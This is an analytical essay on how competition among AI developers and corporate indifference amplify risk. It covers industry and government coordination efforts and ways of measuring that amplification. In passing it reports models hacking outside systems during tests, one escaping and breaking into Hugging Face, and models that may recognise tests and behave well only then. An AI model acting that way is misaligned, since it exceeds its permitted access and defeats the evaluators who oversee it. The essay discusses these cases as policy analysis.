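In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published slides from Meta's internal research, one of which stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for most problems in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The findings rest on teenagers' own accounts of what affected them, so they cannot establish what Instagram caused. They can still show that the company had reason to worry, which is the relevant question for a charge of indifference.

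Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so it is implausible that the company was unaware of the text. Bureaucratic failure is still a possible explanation, since the document ran to more than 200 pages and a reviewer may have skimmed it. Nothing in the rules shows that a rival's product prompted them.

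### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Many of the requests and images were posted publicly on X, so the company could see the harm as it happened.

X restricted the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

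A slow response over the holidays could explain the first few days, but not the first restriction, which left the tool available to anyone who paid. By then the company knew of the abuse, and it had an obvious alternative, since it adopted one within the week. Its managers' discussions in between are not public, and there is no public evidence that they were worried about losing users to a rival.

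### Indifference without a close rival

In all five cases, the evidence that the company knew of a problem is better than the evidence that competition made it go ahead.

| Case | Best evidence that the company knew | Best evidence that competition mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Official finding on phone use | Press reports of a launch deadline and a large gap behind Waymo |
| Cruise, after the crash | Company's published inquiry and its later admission | Press reports of a revenue target; none about the false statements |
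| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Company's admission that testers had doubts | None in the company's account |
| Meta's chatbots | Company's confirmation that the rules were genuine | None in the rules |
| Grok | Public posts on the company's own network | None public |

This difference is partly an artefact of what gets written down. Warnings are often sent by email, but executives can feel competitive pressure without recording it. The lack of a document mentioning that pressure is therefore only weak evidence that competition played no part.

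Some of the failures are still hard to blame on competition, because they saved almost no time or money. Uber's policy required drug tests, but the operator in the Tempe crash never had one, even afterwards, when her supervisor was at the scene. The NTSB did not think drugs had played a part, but it took the lapse as a sign of a poor safety culture. A supervisor could have watched a sample of the film from the cars in a few hours a week. Cruise's press team could have corrected its statement by deleting one sentence.

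The Cruise case also shows that a company might hide a problem even if it had no competitors. A monopoly robotaxi service would still need a permit and the public's trust, so it would have the same reason to keep quiet about dragging a pedestrian. Competition can strengthen that motive, but ending competition would not remove it. Indifference therefore needs its own remedies and counts as a separate risk amplifier, even though it often occurs alongside competitive pressure.

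Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars is the clearest case in which competitive pressure and corporate indifference may have worked together. The change let Uber test more cars when it was far behind Waymo, and it went against some employees' advice. Nobody can say what Uber would have done without Waymo to catch, because it was also running out of time to stop losing money.

### Why these cases may mislead

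People know about all these cases because something went wrong, which makes warnings look better at predicting harm than they are. Suppose employees object to 600 of 1,000 product releases, and 3% of releases cause serious harm whether or not anyone objected. Then 18 releases with objections and 12 without would cause serious harm. An investigator who looked only at those 30 releases would find an ignored warning in 60% of them, even though releases with objections were no more likely to cause harm.

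To find out whether ignoring warnings is dangerous, researchers would also need data on the other 970 releases and a count of the products that companies fixed, delayed or cancelled after a warning. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public, but companies usually have little reason to announce products they decided not to sell. Firms that listen to their engineers may therefore be mostly missing from the public record, which includes government reports on firms that didn't.

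The records are selective even within a single case. Plaintiffs quote the most damaging documents they can find, and companies publish the ones that help them. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise quotes a few dozen messages out of more than 205,000 documents. Cruise had already laid off some witnesses by the time the law firm wanted to talk to them, and a remote operator who worked on the night of the crash told Mathews that nobody from the company had ever asked what happened.

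Hindsight adds a further bias. Miller's email seems prophetic because Herzberg died five days later. If she had crossed the road a minute earlier, the email would have been one more complaint from a manager about training, and its recipients might have dealt with it the following month. A fairer test of indifference would consider only what the recipients could have known on the day the email arrived. By that test, Miller's report that a car was damaged nearly every other day was serious enough to deserve an answer.

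## Attempts by companies and governments to coordinate

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have agreed to publish safety rules, hire auditors and warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to slow AI development together. Some deals do not happen because one of the parties does not want them, so the lack of such an agreement is not necessarily a coordination failure.

### Two rivals test each other's models

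In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily eased some external safeguards for the tests. According to VentureBeat, both found that models built to reason step by step resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

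This exchange needed little trust. Each company immediately got something useful from the other, and neither had to delay a product, because the models were already public. It is therefore weak evidence that the companies could manage a more demanding agreement. A bad result could embarrass a company but could not hold back a release, and the tests did not include OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.

### The request to prepare for a slowdown

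On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

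The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The table shows an early breakdown for the three companies with the most signatures, from the researcher Andrew Trask, as quoted by thezvi.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
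| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough estimates because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior leaders, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. In thezvi's view, the only conspicuous absence was SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the petition's language, so the petition was not only the work of worried staff.

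The signatories broadly agree that the world should have a way to slow AI development, but they agree much less about using it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments from some signatories who said much the same. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

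Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped models or the end of humanity, and that readers could pick the milder meaning. thezvi replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. That is probably true, but it also makes the signatures less informative, since someone who fears extinction would accept very different deals from someone who fears cybersecurity problems.

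### Each side asks the other to build the brake

On 4 August, the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). By then, Altman had said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company gave details of the pause two weeks later.

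On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) say the framework should be jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they do not want the framework to replace government action.

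The employees had asked the government to build the tools, and the legislators asked the companies to do it. Both requests are reasonable, because the companies know how to measure progress in AI and a government can compel a reluctant rival to take part. But each side can put off starting by saying that the work is the other's responsibility.

Verification is the most obvious obstacle to such a framework. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Without it, a company that slows down has to take its rivals' word that they are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating can be worthwhile if it takes a long time to detect.

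A lack of government power is a less convincing explanation, at least within the United States. According to Nolan, the Trump administration spent the two months before the petition restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government that can hold back individual models could probably impose a common rule on American companies if it wanted to, but it could not impose one on companies in China.

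### One company refuses and another steps in

In early 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. According to Axios, critics thought OpenAI's agreement allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

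Whether this was a coordination failure depends on how much the companies minded such uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military contract is worth 5 units, split equally between companies A and B if both supply the models, and that each company counts the military's use of AI in these ways as a loss of 3 units, whoever supplies it. Each cell gives the value to A, then to B.

| | B refuses | B supplies |
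|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A supplies** | 2, −3 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each company does better by supplying the models whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a coordination failure, and a binding pact to refuse would solve it. But if each company counted the loss as only 1 unit, they would get 1.5 each when both supplied and nothing when both refused, so neither would want a pact. Both companies would supply the models in either case, so OpenAI's quick deal does not show how much it minded.

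If the Defense Department imposes a penalty of 2 units on any company that refuses, a joint refusal leaves each company with −2, worse than the −0.5 each gets when both supply. Even companies with strong objections would then have no reason to make a pact. Here the government was the customer and punished the company that held back, whereas discussions of AI races usually treat governments as the enforcers of restraint.

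### What became of the Seoul promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

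Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at most 60% of the signatories had published one. This was the easiest commitment to meet, and anyone can check it by looking at a company's website. Companies that published nothing faced no penalty. The promise to stop was much harder to check, because each company set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

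The Seoul commitments may still have led some companies to write frameworks they would not have written without a public deadline, and outsiders can hold a company to a written rule. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies closest to the frontier, had frameworks before Seoul and so had the least to change.

Governments also made promises at Seoul, where 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The declaration at the Paris summit set no such thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain, by contrast, objected that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security.

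The names of the summits also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" in Britain in 2023 to "AI Action Summit" in France and then "AI Impact Summit" in India in February 2026. Soon after the Indian summit, Axios observed that these meetings were increasingly about commercialisation rather than guardrails. Better verification would not have saved the Paris declaration, because its text was so vague that there was almost nothing to verify, and the United States did not want an agreement centred on safety.

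### The White House Accord

By September 2026, several of the same companies had disclosed that their models had hacked or entered outside systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new term for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

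- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

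The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

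The accord originally had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

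These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has announced a timetable by New Year's Day. But the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work and states no penalty for companies that miss a deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a narrow task and keep the findings private without missing any of the five deadlines.

Political pressure could make up for some of this. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports these figures and adds that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. However, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force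 overseeing the accord has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The companies therefore cannot be sure how seriously the government will take a missed deadline.

The accord succeeded as coordination in one respect, because six rivals accepted the same obligations on the same day. They could agree partly because the obligations did not threaten any rival's position in the race. None of the obligations limits speed, so the labs in Gan's model race just as fast with the accord as without it. The accord does not contain the pacing framework that the state legislators had asked for less than four weeks earlier.

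### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI three times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing on AI guardrails ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The later meetings produced more, but some of the reported results are much better sourced than others.

| Meeting | Reported result | Who confirmed it |
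|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Both governments |
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | The White House |
| November, Shenzhen | Some joint guardrails are necessary | Trump, without details |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television |

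The incident channel is the firmest of these. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced it on 26 September, after a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs. The White House gave the date for the dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

A channel of this kind can work between countries that distrust each other. Suppose an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate. The US government would want to use the channel to explain quickly, and the Chinese government would want to hear the explanation before retaliating, though it might not believe it. Neither government would have to slow its AI industry to use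 the channel.

The agreement on military AI is much less solid. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). That wording could cover military decisions, but it does not commit either army to anything specific.

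By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. A written text at least shows that the two sides agreed to the same words, though it does not guarantee compliance.

Neither the United States nor China has explained how their new military understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer is involved in the decision whether they spend an hour studying a target or have five seconds to approve the computer's recommendation. A foreign inspector watching the strike could not tell which had happened, or whether any human had approved it. Uber's experience with its test cars suggests that an officer with five seconds might soon stop paying attention.

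Distrust is one obstacle to a bigger deal. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). American officials can see the restrictions as a way to keep dangerous technology from a rival, while Chinese officials may see them as proof that Washington wants to win the race and will use any slowdown to stay ahead.

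Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). If these statements reflect what they believe, Trump sees less to gain from a deal than Xi does. But China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down, so Xi would have a reason to recommend caution even if he were not worried. Trump has the opposite incentive because the United States is ahead.

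### Which failures fit the strict definition

A case counts as a coordination failure if every party would have accepted a binding deal. The record is clear on this for only some of the cases.

| Attempt | Main obstacle | Would every party have accepted a binding deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul promises to halt development | No penalty, and companies set their own thresholds | Possibly; Anthropic blames a collective action problem |
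| Refusing certain military uses | A rival was willing to supply, and the customer punished refusal | Unknown |
| Paris declaration | The United States did not want a safety agreement | No |
| Pacing the Frontier | No means of verification, and differing estimates of the risk | Some companies perhaps, but nobody has agreed terms |
| US and China talks on limits | Distrust, and differing estimates of the risk | Unknown |

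This table omits the White House Accord because the companies reached the deal they wanted. If the accord fails to reduce the danger, the most likely reason is that the companies wanted too little, or that the public, who would suffer much of the harm, had no part in the negotiations. That would be an externality rather than a coordination failure between the companies.

A conditional offer would help settle some of the doubtful cases. Suppose a government drafted a verified pacing agreement that took effect only once every major developer had signed. A company that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals could sign at no risk, because it would be bound only if they were too. A company that refused would probably not want the deal, though it might object to particular terms or doubt that inspectors could detect cheating. Endorsing a petition for unspecified tools is a much weaker test,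 since it commits the company to nothing.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think fear of China is a large part of the problem. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could push countries into starting one. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that claims of a race between the United States and China to superintelligence exaggerate how far China is pursuing that goal. In this view, the Chinese government has concentrated on using AI across the economy, and American companies and officials invoke a Chinese push for superintelligence to argue against regulation at home.

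Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the idea that such talk feeds a race. In the model's middle range, each side races only because it expects the other to, and would slow down if it expected restraint. A politician who persuades both sides that the other will never stop can therefore cause a race that neither wants. People who worry about AI safety can have the same effect. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every country is under "intense competitive pressure", and one of its signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described the world as "locked in a deadly race".

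The usual reply is that the competition is real, whatever it is called. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. A Chinese company can develop more advanced models to win customers even if Beijing has no plan to build superintelligence. A government's intentions can also change quickly, and one that had started such a project would have reason to hide it.

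Chinese companies compete, but that does not show that the Chinese government would reject a deal. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. This at least complicates the argument that the United States cannot consider limits because China never would. Xi may not have meant it, but Washington could find out by proposing terms that China would have to accept or refuse.

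The critique also explains only part of the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, investors and researchers in the same city, and would do so even if nobody mentioned China. No one has established how much of the speed of AI development comes from fear of a foreign rival and how much from the companies' competition with each other.

### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

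Another objection is that the companies asking for a slowdown are already ahead. thezvi acknowledges that some opponents dismiss the petition as profit-seeking. If regulators slow everyone down or require expensive approvals, a start-up may never catch up. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, since they cannot recall a model once they have released it.

Both sides of the debate over open models can cite Anthropic's record. Willison reports that the company did not sign a statement about open models and published its own position instead. In it, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, is one way for weaker companies to catch up. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

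Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on the rule used. Suppose two companies improve at the same speed and the second is six months behind. If a rule halves both speeds, the second company needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead lasts twice as long. If the rule instead sets a ceiling at the leader's current level until safety research catches up, the second company reaches that ceiling after six months, and the leader loses an advantage it had spent billions of dollars to gain.

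A proposal can also serve a company's interests and make the world safer. In Gan's model, two racing labs are less dangerous than three, so a rule that kept out a third lab would reduce the danger by protecting the other two. Customers would face higher prices and less choice, and the two labs would still be racing each other.

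## How amplification could be measured

Most estimates of how much competition adds to the danger of AI come from asking experts. In the largest such survey, experts rated competition as severe as the highest-rated risks, but their ratings do not measure how much safer AI would be without competition. Measuring this would require better survey questions, some methods from engineering, and records that AI companies mostly do not share.

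### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. The study covers 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only those they claimed to know about. Sixty-eight experts claimed expertise in competition between AI developers or states.

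For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

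| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Competition tied for first on severity but came fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, it was not among the five most common choices. The people who study competition may understand it better than the other experts do, or they may study it because it already worried them.

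The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. For competition, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. If all 68 experts answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between individuals. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, a few experts must have given very high figures while many gave low ones.

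The researchers acknowledge that their experts specialized in AI risk and had no proven record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The researchers also deliberately left "pragmatic" safeguards vague, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another an international treaty.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

The survey lists competition alongside the risks it amplifies, so experts can count the same deaths twice, once under competition and again under dangerous capabilities. The study's figures imply a 34.5% chance of at least one catastrophe if these two risks are independent, but only 21.5% if every catastrophe caused by competition also involves dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not ask how much the risks overlap, but they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

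Some experts' comments show this kind of counting. One expert changed their scores for competition after deciding that severe harms in other categories, such as accidents caused by cutting corners, could be traced to competition. Another cited a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. A third gave "governance failure", a separate item on the list, a 40% chance of catastrophe, partly because it leads to racing. A single disaster could therefore be counted under governance failure, competition and dangerous capabilities.

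The estimated benefits of safeguards have the same problem. The experts expected safeguards to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points each for competition and for dangerous capabilities. If dangerous capabilities become safer because competition is less intense, both figures partly include the same improvement.

A better survey would leave competition off the list of risks and ask about each base risk twice. For misuse, it would ask how likely a catastrophe is if developers compete as they do now, and how likely it would be if they did not. The difference between a respondent's two answers would show how much they think competition amplifies the risk.

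### Ratio, share and difference

Suppose an expert answers 12% with competition and 8% without. There are three common ways to express the effect:

- **The risk ratio** is 12 divided by 8, or 1.5. Competition makes the catastrophe one and a half times as likely.
- **The attributable share** is the part of the risk that would disappear without competition. Here it is 4 of the 12 points, or a third.
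- **The risk difference** is 4 percentage points.

Toby Ord's "existential risk factor" can be measured as a risk difference, the amount by which removing the factor would lower the total risk of existential catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord imagines ruling out war between great powers for a century and guesses that the total risk would fall by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the threat of such a war accounts for about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. Ord likes this measure because it lets him compare a risk factor directly with a risk. He thinks asteroids, for instance, pose far less than a 1% risk per century, so by his figures preventing a great-power war would do more good than deflecting every asteroid.

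The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as two invented factors show.

| | Risk without it | Risk with it | Ratio | Share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor A | 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 50% | 1 point |
| Factor B | 10% | 13% | 1.3 | 23% | 3 points |

Factor A has the higher ratio, but a government that could remove only one factor should remove B. Ratios are more useful for learning about rare disasters from common accidents. If competition doubled the rate of minor failures, a reasonable first guess would be that it doubled the rate of major ones too, though that could easily be wrong.

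Attributable shares do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose an accident happens only when a company rushes a release and a manager also ignores a warning. Removing either cause would prevent every such accident, so each has a share of 100%. Ord makes the same point about his buttons. Once someone has pressed one, pressing the next may achieve less than it would have alone. This is also why Gan's estimate of how much danger comes from the contest for the prize depends heavily on which cause is considered first.

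"Without competition" is also ambiguous. It could mean a single developer, six developers bound by a treaty, or six developers who don't care who wins. Each baseline would give a different ratio, so anyone who reports a ratio needs to say which baseline they used.

### Doubts about the estimates

*A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord's probabilities rest on his own and other experts' intuitions, which nobody can check because there is no record of past existential catastrophes to compare them with. Its four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

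Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise, though not necessarily more accurate. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, poppinfresh (2022) did this for war between great powers and arrived at a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster before 2100. The estimate covers wars that destroy civilisation directly or leave it too weak to survive the next disaster. It omits the kind of amplification that applies to AI, in which international tension makes other risks worse without a war, because poppinfresh was too uncertain about these effects to model them usefully.

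It is uncertain even whether tension between countries increases or reduces risk. Tension can hinder cooperation and speed up the development of dangerous technology, but poppinfresh points out that it can also lead countries to build better defences and try different policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake.

### Checks that fail together

Reliability engineers study a similar problem. A power plant might have two backup pumps that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. But a single flood or a badly trained mechanic could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

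The simplest way to model it is to assume that a fraction β (beta) of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable every pump at once. If each pump fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately βq + ((1 − β)q)². With q at 10%, that chance is 1.8% if β is 10% and 5.3% if β is 50%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer's safety checks. Suppose the company's own tests and an outside evaluator's each miss 10% of serious flaws. If the two are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. But an early release date can shorten both tests, and some flaws will then get past both for the same reason. A third check would cut the share of missed flaws from 1% to 0.1% if all three were independent, but only from 1.8% to 1.1% with β at 10%, because the release date shortens the third check too.

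Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar danger after release, when many institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure and their failures become correlated. Investigators could estimate β for safety checks without waiting for a catastrophe, by recording which checks missed each flaw found after a release and whether they missed it for the same reason.

### Multipliers for time pressure

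Engineers also estimate how often people make mistakes. SPAR-H, a method developed for nuclear power plants, starts with a normal error rate and multiplies it by numbers for conditions such as stress, training and available time. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, list the multipliers for an operator who has to work out what has gone wrong:

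| Time available | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of the average time needed | 10 |
| Enough on average | 1 |
| Up to twice as much, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| More than twice as much, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 |

An operator with a little over three times as much time as another could therefore be a thousand times less likely to make a mistake. Laumann and Rasmussen consider the lowest multiplier very optimistic and suggest dropping it. They also suggest raising the multiplier for extreme time pressure from 10 to 50. The existing multipliers come largely from an older method. Where that method and other sources gave no usable error rate, SPAR-H's developers relied on expert judgement, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The multipliers are therefore partly opinions, like the Delphi ratings.

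Applying these numbers to AI companies would be a mistake. An operator responding to an alarm knows that something is wrong and has minutes to find it, while a team testing a model has days or weeks to look for a flaw that may not exist.

The method can count one problem twice. Analysts' ratings for available time and for stress correlate at 0.67, probably because a shortage of time is stressful. An analyst who multiplies the estimated error rate by 10 for the shortage and by 5 for the stress may therefore have raised it fiftyfold for a single problem. Someone who used one multiplier for competition and another for short tests would make the same mistake, since shortening tests is one of the main ways competition could do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any single formula that multiplies the same factors for every kind of AI catastrophe, because the relevant factors differ.

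### A worked example: one week or 26

The effect of testing time on the chance of missing a single flaw is easier to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a serious flaw that testers take eight weeks to find on average, and that their chance of finding it is the same each week until they do. The chance that they haven't found it after t weeks is e^(−t/8), where e is about 2.718. That is 88% after one week and 4% after 26 weeks, so a one-week test is about 23 times as likely to miss the flaw as a 26-week test.

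The figure of 23 depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The first row of the table is the example above, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Flaw remains after 1 week | Flaw remains after 26 weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks to find on average | 88% | 3.9% | 23 |
| Easier flaw: two weeks | 61% | 0.0002% | 270,000 |
| Harder flaw: 52 weeks | 98% | 61% | 1.6 |
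| Half of flaws take two weeks, half take 14 | 77% | 7.8% | 10 |
| No test can find a fifth of flaws | 91% | 23% | 3.9 |
| The company fixes only half the flaws it finds | 94% | 52% | 1.8 |

In the fourth row, the average is still eight weeks, but testers find the easy flaws first and then slow down, which is more realistic than a constant rate. The fifth row could apply to a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. In the last row, corporate indifference removes most of the benefit of a long test.

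Choosing an average of eight weeks also makes the gap between the two tests, 84 percentage points, about as large as it can be. The gap would be smaller for a much easier flaw, which testers would find fairly soon anyway, and for a much harder one, which they would often miss even with 26 weeks.

Calendar time is also only a rough measure of effort. Ten teams that never duplicated one another's work would miss the eight-week flaw only 29% of the time after one week. And a missed flaw may never cause harm.

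Companies could replace the invented figure of eight weeks with data. They could plant known flaws in a copy of a model and time how long testers take to find them. They could also have two teams test the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the teams together found 25. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of flaw, which is another case of common-cause failure.

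### Why one cut raises several risks

A developer usually checks for several dangers in the same few weeks before a release. Suppose a model has three flaws: it helps with biological weapons, it helps with hacking, and it deceives its users. Suppose also that each flaw takes eight weeks to find on average. A one-week test would miss all three 69% of the time, while a 26-week test would miss all three about once in 17,000 times.

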